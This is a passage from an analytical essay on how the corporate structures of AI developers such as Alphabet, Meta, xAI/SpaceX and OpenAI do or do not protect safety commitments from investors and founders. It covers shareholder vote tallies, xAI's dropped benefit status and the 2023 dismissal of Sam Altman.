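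Hart and Zingales discuss solutions for founders that include protective terms in the certificate, supervoting stock and boards modeled on those of charitable foundations. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes, all of these take power from stockholders and give it to the board or a controlling holder. Devices that protect a safety committee from a bidder therefore also protect a founder who wants to abolish it. Hart and Zingales also favored letting stockholders vote on company policy. Stockholders who refuse to sell give up the bidder's premium, but they can vote without giving it up, so people who would sell to the bidder might still vote to keep the committee.

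The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that AI developers guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies without many anonymous stockholders, yet they limited investors' power while giving large amounts of stock to employees and to the technology companies that supplied their computing power. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as any investor does and can cripple the company by leaving. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed him in November 2023, employees whose stock had recently risen with the company's valuation threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board gave way within days.

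The chapter states that its account of what happened there is only speculation. Loyalty to Altman, or a belief that the board had behaved badly, would have produced the same threat. Employees can also use their leverage to support safety if enough of them care about it, although a researcher who resigns in protest leaves the company with one fewer employee who does.

One proposed remedy is to pay employees more stock if the company meets safety goals. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that is itself drifting from the company's mission would be a poor judge. Stock awards also typically run for about three years, while some of the harm might appear much later. Another proposal is for the company to raise money through bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, or through cheap loans that turn into stock if it abandons its mission. Both would penalize the company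 financially for drifting from its mission. But few investors want to buy them, so a company that needs tens of billions of dollars cannot rely on this funding.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, drew a broader conclusion in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he thinks a company that is serious about a social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives, and that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. For catastrophic risks, he wants government control like that applied to nuclear proliferation. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, sees a larger role for corporate law, which he maintains already regulates AI. He notes that Musk and Altman took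 their dispute over how to build the technology to court as a matter of charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control. This shows that corporate law can decide who runs a developer, but in the example of the $1,000 billion company, any of the lawful owners would have gained from abolishing the committee's power.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard Law School, argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) that people appointed to guard a mission may do too much, as well as too little, which is the usual complaint. Doing too much, they argue, can hurt both investors and the mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's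 contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestments by American states followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI's board did similar damage in 2023, when it nearly wiped out investors and may have left the company less safe. They count only three companies that have ever had guardians able to overrule investors. The third is Anthropic, so the pattern rests on two cases. The OpenAI case is partly conjecture, since nobody knows how safe the company would have been if the board's dismissal of Sam Altman had succeeded. Unilever's stockholders had other reasons to be unhappy in those months, including the company's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer-health business.

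Fried and Reiter expect future companies to copy Anthropic, whose stockholders can end its trust by a supermajority vote. They call this power a "kill switch" and think it will deter the trustees from doing too much. It would deter them just as well from delaying a profitable model whose risks fall mainly on outsiders, because the stockholders who could remove them would lose money from the delay.

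## Google and Meta: safety commitments in founder-controlled companies

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are ordinary Delaware corporations whose founders hold supervoting stock. Neither has a trust, charity or public-benefit duty for investors to remove, and a safety commitment at either one lasts only as long as the founders and their managers want it to. This makes them a baseline for comparison with companies that have more elaborate governance.

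Alphabet has three classes of stock, which carry one, ten and no votes per share. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) puts Larry Page and Sergey Brin's share of the votes at 52.7%. The ten-vote Class B shares make up 6.9% of the stock and carry 58.9% of the votes. Alphabet pays its employees in non-voting stock, which it can issue without reducing the founders' voting power. The attendance figures in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) imply that Meta's Class B stock was about 14% of the shares and 61% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of it.

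When Page and Brin first sold shares to the public in 2004, they defended this arrangement by telling buyers that they wanted to make long-term bets without worrying about quarterly results. Alphabet's board still argues that the structure gives it strategic flexibility and that other safeguards protect investors. Meta's board has also argued that the structure insulates it from short-term pressure.

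The same insulation can protect a safety commitment from investors and bidders, as long as the founder wants to keep it. The leaders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to get protection that didn't depend on what Google's founders wanted.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, made the sale conditional on Google setting up an ethics board and not using DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that lawyers had put part of this into a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to the magazine's source, the contract gave the ethics board ultimate control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking) that DeepMind built. Google did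 not publish the contract or name the board's members.

Over the next few years the founders asked for much more. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal account of the talks. DeepMind's leaders proposed a partial spinout and, among other options, a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. In 2019 alone, Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

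Google ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead, which gave little power to anyone outside management. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

If the report is right, the ethics agreement was a contract. The ban on military use was a condition of the sale, but without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether it was binding or who could enforce it. The spinout and the nonprofit structure never got past negotiation, so Google broke no contract by refusing them.

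Even a well-drafted contract would have had a weakness, because after the sale Google owned DeepMind outright and employed the founders who had negotiated against it. The founders had the most leverage in 2013, when Facebook was also interested in buying the company. By 2021 they could threaten little beyond resignation. When a founder amends the certificate after selling shares, the seller is changing the terms, but here the buyer could revise them after the founders had handed over the company.

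### Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's AI Principles came from a dispute with its employees. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the principles. They included a list of applications Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

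The principles were a published policy, the easiest kind of document to change. In a 2024 shareholder proposal, *AI Principles and Board Oversight*, the investment firm Trillium questioned whether Alphabet's board was supervising the social effects of the company's products closely enough. As evidence, it cited the erratic behavior of Google's Bard chatbot and doubts about whether the company could comply with children's privacy law.

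On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list without a stockholder vote. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new version in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Hassabis, who had helped make a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind, was now explaining why Google no longer had such a pledge.

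Google replaced the list with promises of human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." It also promised to proceed where it judges that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. An employee could have argued that a weapons contract broke the old text, but under the new text managers weigh the benefits and risks of each contract themselves.

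Employees objected, but with less effect than in 2018. Some posted criticism on an internal message board, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join a union, partly because Google had dropped the pledge. Google did not restore it. Employees' stock gave them no vote, and Google had fired about 50 people a year earlier after sit-in protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, which may have discouraged others from protesting.

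Alphabet's shares fell about 7% the day after the announcement. We can infer almost nothing about investors' views of the pledge from this drop, because Google had published its quarterly results on the same afternoon as the announcement. Cloud revenue had missed forecasts, and the company planned $75 billion of capital spending for 2025, far more than analysts expected.

Stockholders also could not respond quickly, because the deadline for proposals to the June 2025 meeting had passed in December 2024. The first ballot on which they could have asked the company to restore the pledge was in June 2026, and none of the ten proposals on it included that request.

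### What stockholders voted for

Investors put proposals on other AI questions to a vote, and the boards of both companies opposed them. Most asked for a report. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* gives the wording of one, which sought an annual assessment of the risks that improper use of data in AI poses to the company and to public welfare. Such proposals are requests, so a board may ignore one even if a majority supports it.

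Neither company publishes results by class of stock, so support among other investors has to be estimated by subtracting the founders' votes. Meta's 2025 vote on a child-safety report shows the method. The official count was 669,263,526 votes for and 4,314,033,460 against, or 13.4% support. The 342,865,499 Class B shares at the meeting carried ten votes each, making 3,428,654,990. If all of those went against the proposal, everybody else cast 885,378,470 votes against it, and support among them was:

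669,263,526 ÷ (669,263,526 + 885,378,470) = 43.0%

If founders cast a fraction *f* of the votes and always vote no, a proposal that wins a share *s* of all votes has won *s*/(1 − *f*) of the votes cast by everyone else. At Meta *f* is about 0.69, so a proposal that gets 16% of all votes has won over half of the non-founder votes.

Alphabet's founders held 52.7% of 14.18 billion votes in 2026, or about 7.47 billion. The table below subtracts that number for both 2026 and 2025. The 2025 counts are rounded and come from TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*, and the 2024 counts come from Alphabet (2024). Open MIC, a nonprofit that filed the 2024 misinformation proposal with two other groups, calculated in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) that support was 45.7% without the founders and a few other insiders. That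 implies subtracting about 7.76 billion votes, and the table subtracts the same number for the 2024 advertising proposal. For Meta in 2026, the newsletter writer corpgov subtracted Zuckerberg's 3,418,879,127 votes in *Meta AGM Results*. The approximate Meta counts for that year are calculated from the newsletter's percentages.

| Meeting and proposal | For (millions) | Against (millions) | Official support | Support without founders |
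|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2024: report on AI misinformation | 2,223 | 10,396 | 17.6% | 45.7% |
| Alphabet 2024: human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 2,342 | 10,276 | 18.6% | 48.2% |
| Alphabet 2025: report on AI data usage | 1,540 | 10,900 | 12.4% | about 31% |
| Alphabet 2026: report on AI data usage | 1,511 | 10,807 | 12.3% | 31.2% |
| Alphabet 2026: report on AI misinformation | 1,146 | 11,180 | 9.3% | 23.6% |
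| Alphabet 2026: AI oversight in the Audit Committee's mandate | 461 | 11,863 | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Alphabet 2026: one vote per share | 3,847 | 8,503 | 31.1% | 78.9% |
| Meta 2025: report on child safety | 669 | 4,314 | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Meta 2025: report on deepfakes in child exploitation | 321 | 4,656 | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| Meta 2025: report on AI data usage | 494 | 4,481 | 9.9% | 31.9% |
| Meta 2025: one vote per share | 1,287 | 3,702 | 25.8% | 82.5% |
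| Meta 2026: report on AI data usage | about 505 | about 4,450 | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta 2026: data protection and AI chatbots | about 330 | about 4,630 | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta 2026: one vote per share | about 1,315 | about 3,645 | 26.5% | 85.2% |

One AI proposal outside the table did win a majority of the other votes. According to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, 53.6% of independent votes at Meta's 2024 meeting favored a report on misinformation from generative AI. (The group's later press release has 56.3%, probably with two digits swapped.)

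Whether most independent shareholders supported the misinformation proposal at Alphabet that year depends on who counts as independent. Subtracting only the founders' votes leaves in those of early investors and other insiders who also own Class B stock. Subtracting all Class B votes raises support from 45.7% to about 52%, even using the lower number of Class B shares outstanding in 2026. The choice of which votes to subtract also explains why *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* reports 95.9% support for equal voting, compared with 78.9% in the table.

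Since 2024, though, most AI proposals would have failed even if the founders' votes had not been counted. Support among outside shareholders for the misinformation report at Alphabet roughly halved in two years. Large asset managers have backed far fewer social and environmental proposals in recent years, and many may have thought these reports were not worth having. The same investors voted overwhelmingly for equal voting rights. They seem to want more power over the company, but there is little sign that they would use it to demand stricter AI oversight.

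None of these proposals would have given anyone the power to delay a model's release. The 2026 request to write AI oversight into the mandate of Alphabet's Audit Committee came closest, and it received the least support. The board replied that it had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once in 2025. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) describes it as independent and responsible for legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, but does not mention any power to stop a release.

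A lawsuit is a likelier reason for Alphabet's board committee on risk and compliance than the request for AI oversight. In mid-2025, Alphabet settled a case that pension funds holding its stock had brought on its behalf over its antitrust troubles. It agreed to create the committee and to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests instead that the request prompted the company to act before the vote.

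The founders' votes also decide who sits on the board. John Elkann, a Meta director who attended only about 70% of his meetings in 2025, got 82.7% support in 2026, but corpgov calculates that he would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes. Opposition outside Class B was even stronger in a binding 2025 vote on Meta's plan for paying employees in stock. The plan passed, but without Class B the count would have been about 325 million for and 1,236 million against.

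### The bill for ignoring child safety

Investors had put child-safety proposals to Meta's annual meetings since 2020, and Meta had defeated all of them. IPJC's *Child Safety and Harm Reduction Report* (2025), the text of that year's proposal, listed sextortion, grooming and exposure to self-harm content among the dangers to young users. It also cited Meta's own research on how Instagram affected teenagers' self-image. In May 2026, a proposal to link executives' pay to child safety got 3.4% of the vote, or 11.1% excluding Zuckerberg's votes.

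Three months later, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with the attorneys general of dozens of states and territories. They had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks, which Meta denies. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) gives the maximum payment as $17 billion over ten years, while *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) gives $18 billion. In the second account, about $12.7 billion goes to the states regardless, and $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar measures and payments. A court still had to approve the deal.

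The investors were right that child safety was a financial risk. But the states had already sued in 2023, so the filers of the 2025 proposal were partly describing a public lawsuit. The earlier proposals were better warnings. It is hard to say whether following them would have saved Meta money. A report on harm to children might have led the company to fix its products sooner, or it might have given the states more evidence.

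The cost was large, but Meta could easily afford it. Spread over ten years, $12.7 billion is $1.27 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2025 summary* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue rose 26% and the company took a legal charge of $9.89 billion. That charge was presumably mostly for this settlement. Zuckerberg owns between 13% and 14% of the shares, so about $1.7 billion of the cost falls on him. The other stockholders, who could not outvote him, bear the remaining $11 billion.

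The published terms do not change Meta's share classes or board, so Zuckerberg controls the company as he did before. They do give outsiders some oversight of one subject. Meta must have an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources," who may communicate with the attorneys general. It must also set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and block their access from midnight to six, and only a parent can lift either restriction. Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* notes that the engagement-driven feed remains the default for teenagers, although they can switch it off.

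The attorneys general relied on consumer-protection and children's privacy law, which applies to a company whatever its certificate of incorporation says, so unlike at OpenAI, they did not need a charity to supervise. Teenagers who face limits on Instagram can move to TikTok, a problem that investors could not have solved by voting at Meta alone. The settlement addresses this by lowering Meta's default limit from two hours to one and raising its payment if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar terms. But the states acted after years of alleged harm to children and then took almost three more years to reach a settlement, which is too slow to stop the release of a dangerous model.

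## xAI: dropping public-benefit status

Unlike Google and Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. It dropped the status about fourteen months later, and the public didn't find out for more than another year.

### Fourteen months as a benefit corporation

Nevada's business register dates X.AI Corp. to March 9, 2023. A printout from that April, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), lists it only as a "Domestic Corporation", with no sign that it was a benefit corporation. Nevada requires benefit corporations to state their status in their articles of incorporation, so a reader had to open that document to find it. Peterson reported the status near the end of 2023 in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, an article for the news site The Information.

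The Decoder quoted xAI's stated benefit as to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." This is standard wording from the definition of "general public benefit" in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), and every benefit corporation in the state has to pursue that benefit. A company may add a specific benefit of its own, but the wording reported for xAI, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't mention AI.

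xAI ended the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own mission. CNBC reported this from state records in August 2025, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarizes its findings. As late as May 2025, Fortune (2025) was still naming xAI, next to Anthropic, as an AI company that had chosen the form. xAI does not appear to have explained the change publicly.

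xAI also had no obligation to announce the change. Chapter 78B requires a stockholder vote to drop the status but does not require public notice, and a private company does not report such changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The amendment was in the state's records, where anyone could have read it. A missing annual report might have been a clue, because a benefit corporation must post these reports on its website. But if xAI's financial year was the calendar year, its first report would normally have been due at the end of April 2024, only shortly before the status ended.

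### Who had to agree

Dropping public-benefit status is much harder in Nevada than in Delaware, where approval by the board and a simple majority vote of stockholders is enough. Nevada requires two thirds of the votes in every class and series of stock, including stock that normally has no vote, so anyone with just over a third of a single series can block the change. The same requirement applies to a merger that would end the status and to a sale, outside the usual course of business, of substantially all the company's property.

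If xAI followed this procedure, its investors actively approved the change. Venture investors usually receive a separate series of preferred stock in each funding round, and holders of two thirds of each series had to vote in favor. Musk and people close to him may already have held two thirds of every series, in which case the other investors' votes made no difference. Outsiders can't tell which happened without xAI's stockholder list.

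A stockholder who opposes a company becoming a benefit corporation can make it buy their shares at market value, but Chapter 78B gives no such right to a stockholder who opposes the company dropping that status.

### What the status had provided

xAI's public-benefit status provided weak versions of two of the four powers that make up safety oversight. It gave nobody the other two, which are the power to stop a model and the power to replace a director.

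The information came from the annual report that Nevada law requires of benefit corporations. The board writes the report itself, measuring the company against a standard published by an independent organization, and the law does not require an audit. The Decoder wrote that an outsider must assess the company each year, which overstates the requirement. The board must also say whether, in its own opinion, the company failed to pursue its public benefit. If xAI had kept its public-benefit status, later reports would at least have had to cover its environmental performance while it was building data centers around Memphis that run partly on its own gas-fired power.

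The directors' duty was broad and vague. They had to consider how their decisions affected stockholders, employees, customers, the community and the environment, but did not have to put any of these first. They owed no damages if the company failed to create a public benefit, and members of the public could not sue.

The right to sue belonged to the company itself, any director, owners of 5% of a parent company, and stockholders with 2% of a class or series. Stockholders qualify more easily than in Delaware, where they need 2% of all the shares. At the end of 2023, xAI was planning to raise at least $1 billion. If it had raised $1 billion in a single series, an investor who put in $20 million would have qualified. Nevada also lets a company give anyone else the right to sue through its certificate or bylaws. xAI could have given this right to an outside safety organization, which would have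 been real oversight, but there is no sign that it did.

Dropping public-benefit status freed xAI's directors from a loose duty that nobody seems to have tried to enforce. It also meant the public would not get the company's yearly report on itself. The stockholders' veto over mergers probably mattered more, because Musk went on to merge xAI with another company.

### Funding after the change

xAI announced a $6 billion funding round at a $24 billion valuation the same month it dropped the status. A company normally has to amend its certificate to create the new stock for such a round, so the deletion may have been one item in a longer document. xAI raised another $6 billion that December at roughly twice the valuation, and $20 billion more in January 2026, about five months after CNBC's report.

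No investor seems to have objected in public or demanded a lower price. The change could still have reduced xAI's valuation slightly. Investors were bidding up every leading AI developer, so a small discount would be hard to detect in xAI's rising valuations, and 1% of $24 billion is only $240 million. Anthropic, which remained a PBC, also rose steeply in value over the same period, so investors apparently cared more about owning shares in these companies than about their legal form.

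Some of xAI's backers were also unlikely to challenge Musk. Valor Equity Partners, which invested in the May 2024 round, is Antonio Gracias's firm. Gracias has been a director of Musk's rocket and satellite company, SpaceX, since 2010 and was a director of his carmaker, Tesla, from 2007 to 2021, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing.

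### The mergers with X and SpaceX

xAI acquired X, the social network that Musk had bought as Twitter, on March 28, 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. The prospectus describes both as transactions between entities under common control, which means that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. The first deal valued xAI at $80 billion and the second at $250 billion, and in neither case did a rival bidder test the price.

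The second merger turned xAI into a limited liability company inside SpaceX, which cannot be a benefit corporation under Nevada's definition. If xAI had kept its status until then, the merger would have needed two thirds of the votes in every class and series, and any one series could have held out for a safety commitment from SpaceX. Investors lost that veto when xAI dropped the status, though I doubt many would have used it against a deal that raised the paper value of their stock.

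The merger also changed who paid for Grok. In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital spending of $12.7 billion. A separate company losing money at that rate has to keep raising more from investors, who can attach conditions. After the merger, anyone who wanted to set conditions for Grok had to set them for all of SpaceX. The AI business could also draw on money from Starlink, the satellite internet service, whose segment earned $4.4 billion from operations in 2025.

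### SpaceX's terms at its listing

SpaceX confirmed on June 11, 2026, that it was selling its shares at $135 each (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The sale closed four days later and raised about $85.7 billion (SpaceX, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). The new stockholders got about 4.9% of the shares and 1% of the votes.

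Musk has 82.3% of the votes at SpaceX, or slightly more if he exercises his stock options, although he owns less than half of the shares. His power comes from Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share and of which he holds 91.6%. As long as a single Class B share exists, Class B holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up (five of eight). Musk would therefore still choose most of the board if his total votes fell below half, provided he kept most of the Class B stock, whereas Page and Brin would lose their majority at Alphabet if their combined votes fell that far. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chairman and chief executive, so in practice he cannot be removed without his consent.

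The certificate of incorporation gives Class B a separate vote on any change to these rights. It denies Class A holders the separate class votes that Texas law would otherwise give them.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation. It moved there from Delaware, and cash.ch's *Wie das SpaceX-IPO Musk die absolute Kontrolle sichert*, a Reuters report in German, notes that Texas law makes hostile takeovers harder. It also allows tight limits on stockholders, which SpaceX has adopted:

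- To sue on the company's behalf, stockholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price.
- They cannot bring class actions or have a jury. Disputes go to the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as the main fallback if another court refuses to send a case there.
- To put most proposals on the ballot, they need 3% of the voting shares, held for at least six months, and must solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Since everyone except Musk has less than 18%, they would have to solicit Musk.

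The last rule would have stopped the small investors who put AI proposals to Alphabet and Meta from getting them onto the ballot. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* recounts that a Tesla stockholder with nine shares persuaded a Delaware court to cancel Musk's 2018 pay package, which an appeal later restored. The first rule would have stopped that stockholder. Of SpaceX's directors and executives, only Musk and Gracias, through Valor's funds, have 3%.

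Even a plaintiff with $53 billion of stock would have little chance of winning a case about safety. Texas law presumes that directors acted properly, and a plaintiff has to show fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. A careless decision to release a dangerous model would not be enough. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* call the restrictions on where and how to sue untested and expect court challenges.

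The prospectus names two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and does not list AI safety among the duties of either. The full board oversees risk, and management is mainly responsible for assessing it. SpaceX's mission statement retains xAI's aim of understanding the universe, along with making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars." The prospectus presents these as the company's goals and attaches no duty to them that a stockholder could enforce.

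Some investors objected this time. Bruce Herbert, whose firm Newground Social Investment had challenged Musk at Tesla, said in The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights* that the terms closed "the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously." In the same article, the law professor Ann Lipton said most funds would buy anyway, because SpaceX would be such a large part of the market that a manager who stayed out would look bad if the shares rose.

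She seems to have been right. In May, when the press reported these terms, SpaceX was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, and the final price valued it slightly higher. The underwriters also took every extra share on offer. SpaceX might have got a higher price with ordinary stockholder rights, but it kept the terms despite the objections.

Discussing Tesla's AI plans in July 2025, Musk said he wanted enough votes to keep activist investors from taking over, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy." At SpaceX, the other stockholders cannot remove him. But SpaceX, as a listed company, has to report changes to its certificate of incorporation, so stockholders will learn of them sooner than the public learned of xAI's 2024 change.

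## OpenAI to 2024: the profit cap and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Investors in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had no vote on who ran the company, whereas investors in xAI may have had a vote on its benefit status. From 2019 a charity's board controlled OpenAI. The board had no duty to earn investors a return and could dismiss the chief executive whenever it chose. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later.

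### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to sell. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. They set up OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that the nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., ran as general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, a role that carries no right to manage the business. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company.

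The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and controlled the partnership through its general partner. The partnership's first duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came before their financial interests, even if they lost their entire stake.

OpenAI kept this order of priorities when it later moved the business into a limited liability company, in which Microsoft became a minority owner. Under the operating agreement, as quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." OpenAI also warned investors that they might never see a return and would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." By the end of 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the nonprofit controlled a for-profit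 arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled another for-profit company.

The 2019 terms also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a stake in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including any payout.

On paper, this was stronger safety oversight than at any company described so far. The directors could demand any information, stop any model, and replace the chief executive or one another. Only an attorney general could readily hold the directors to their duty. But three of the employees the board was supposed to oversee, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also sat on it. They held three of the eight seats in March 2019 and three of the six in November 2023.

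### The cap in numbers

OpenAI capped the returns of its first-round investors at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which the cap takes effect after $1 billion in returns. If that stake eventually earns $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets $2 billion.

The cap therefore did not weaken an investor's interest in profit until the company had become enormously successful. In this example, the investor bears the full loss from a safety delay as long as the stake's return is below $1 billion. If a delay cut the return from $3 billion to $2.5 billion, only the nonprofit would lose money, because both figures are above the cap.

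Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in 2025. Ignoring dilution, a stake bought when the company was worth $3 billion would reach the hundredfold profit cap at that valuation. In 2019 a return that large had seemed so unlikely that the cap hardly seemed to matter.

Later investors got lower caps, which OpenAI negotiated with each of them. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, notes that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. With a cap of nine times the investment, $10 million would return at most $90 million. The post calls "capped-profit company" a misleading name for a company that negotiated caps individually. OpenAI did not publish most of the caps, so outsiders could not work out how much the nonprofit stood to receive.

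In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that OpenAI had agreed to raise the cap by 20% a year, starting in 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the forum post appeared. If the increases compound, the cap would double in just under four years, and after seven increases, in 2031, a 100-times cap would be about 358 times. Our investor could then keep up to $3.58 billion, and the nonprofit would get nothing from the $3 billion return that would have brought it $2 billion under the old terms. A stake still under the cap would never reach it if it grew by no more than 20% a year.

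Raising the cap moves money from the charity to investors, who therefore had every reason to agree to it. Under the 2019 rules, only directors without a stake could approve the change. Investors had more protection against a cut to their own share. *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits* (Holmes, Drew and Koehn) reports that Microsoft could veto any change to its profit rights. The nonprofit's share, by contrast, depended on how hard a few unpaid or lightly paid directors defended it.

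David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, thinks they did not defend it well. He testified in 2026 as a paid expert for Musk in the lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the California news site Piedmont Exedra, Schizer told the jury that the nonprofit gave up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023 without properly assessing what it got in return. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers had yet to prove. When a lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked which part of its mission it could not afford, Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more.

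The yearly increases had little time to matter, because OpenAI gave up the cap when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

### From 17 to 21 November 2023

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The board's stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in doing its job (OpenAI, 2023). The board gave no example. Brockman lost the chairmanship and quit. That left four directors: Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders without equity in the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

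By Sunday the directors were negotiating their departure. Fortune (2023) reported that they had agreed in principle to step down but had not done so. Altman was willing to return if they left. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was leading the talks between the factions.

Sutskever later confirmed in court that the directors had also met Anthropic to discuss a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over the leadership (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). He was "not excited" about it. OpenAI had already told investors in 2019 that it would merge with an organization that shared its values, even if their payouts fell to zero, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritize.

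The talks with Altman failed at first, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. According to The American Bazaar, within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could take in OpenAI's staff.

On Monday, OpenAI's employees began signing a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports more than 750 signatures, and Particle News puts the share of staff threatening to leave at 95%. Sutskever, who had helped organize the dismissal, also signed.

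On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat.

Messages disclosed in court show how this board was chosen. According to GeekWire, Altman proposed the three names to Nadella and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and asked whether they could "live with it". Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" and therefore risky. Nadella asked to call Summers that night. Altman, whom the board had just fired, was asking Microsoft's executives to approve his future supervisors, although Microsoft had no right to appoint or reject directors of the nonprofit.

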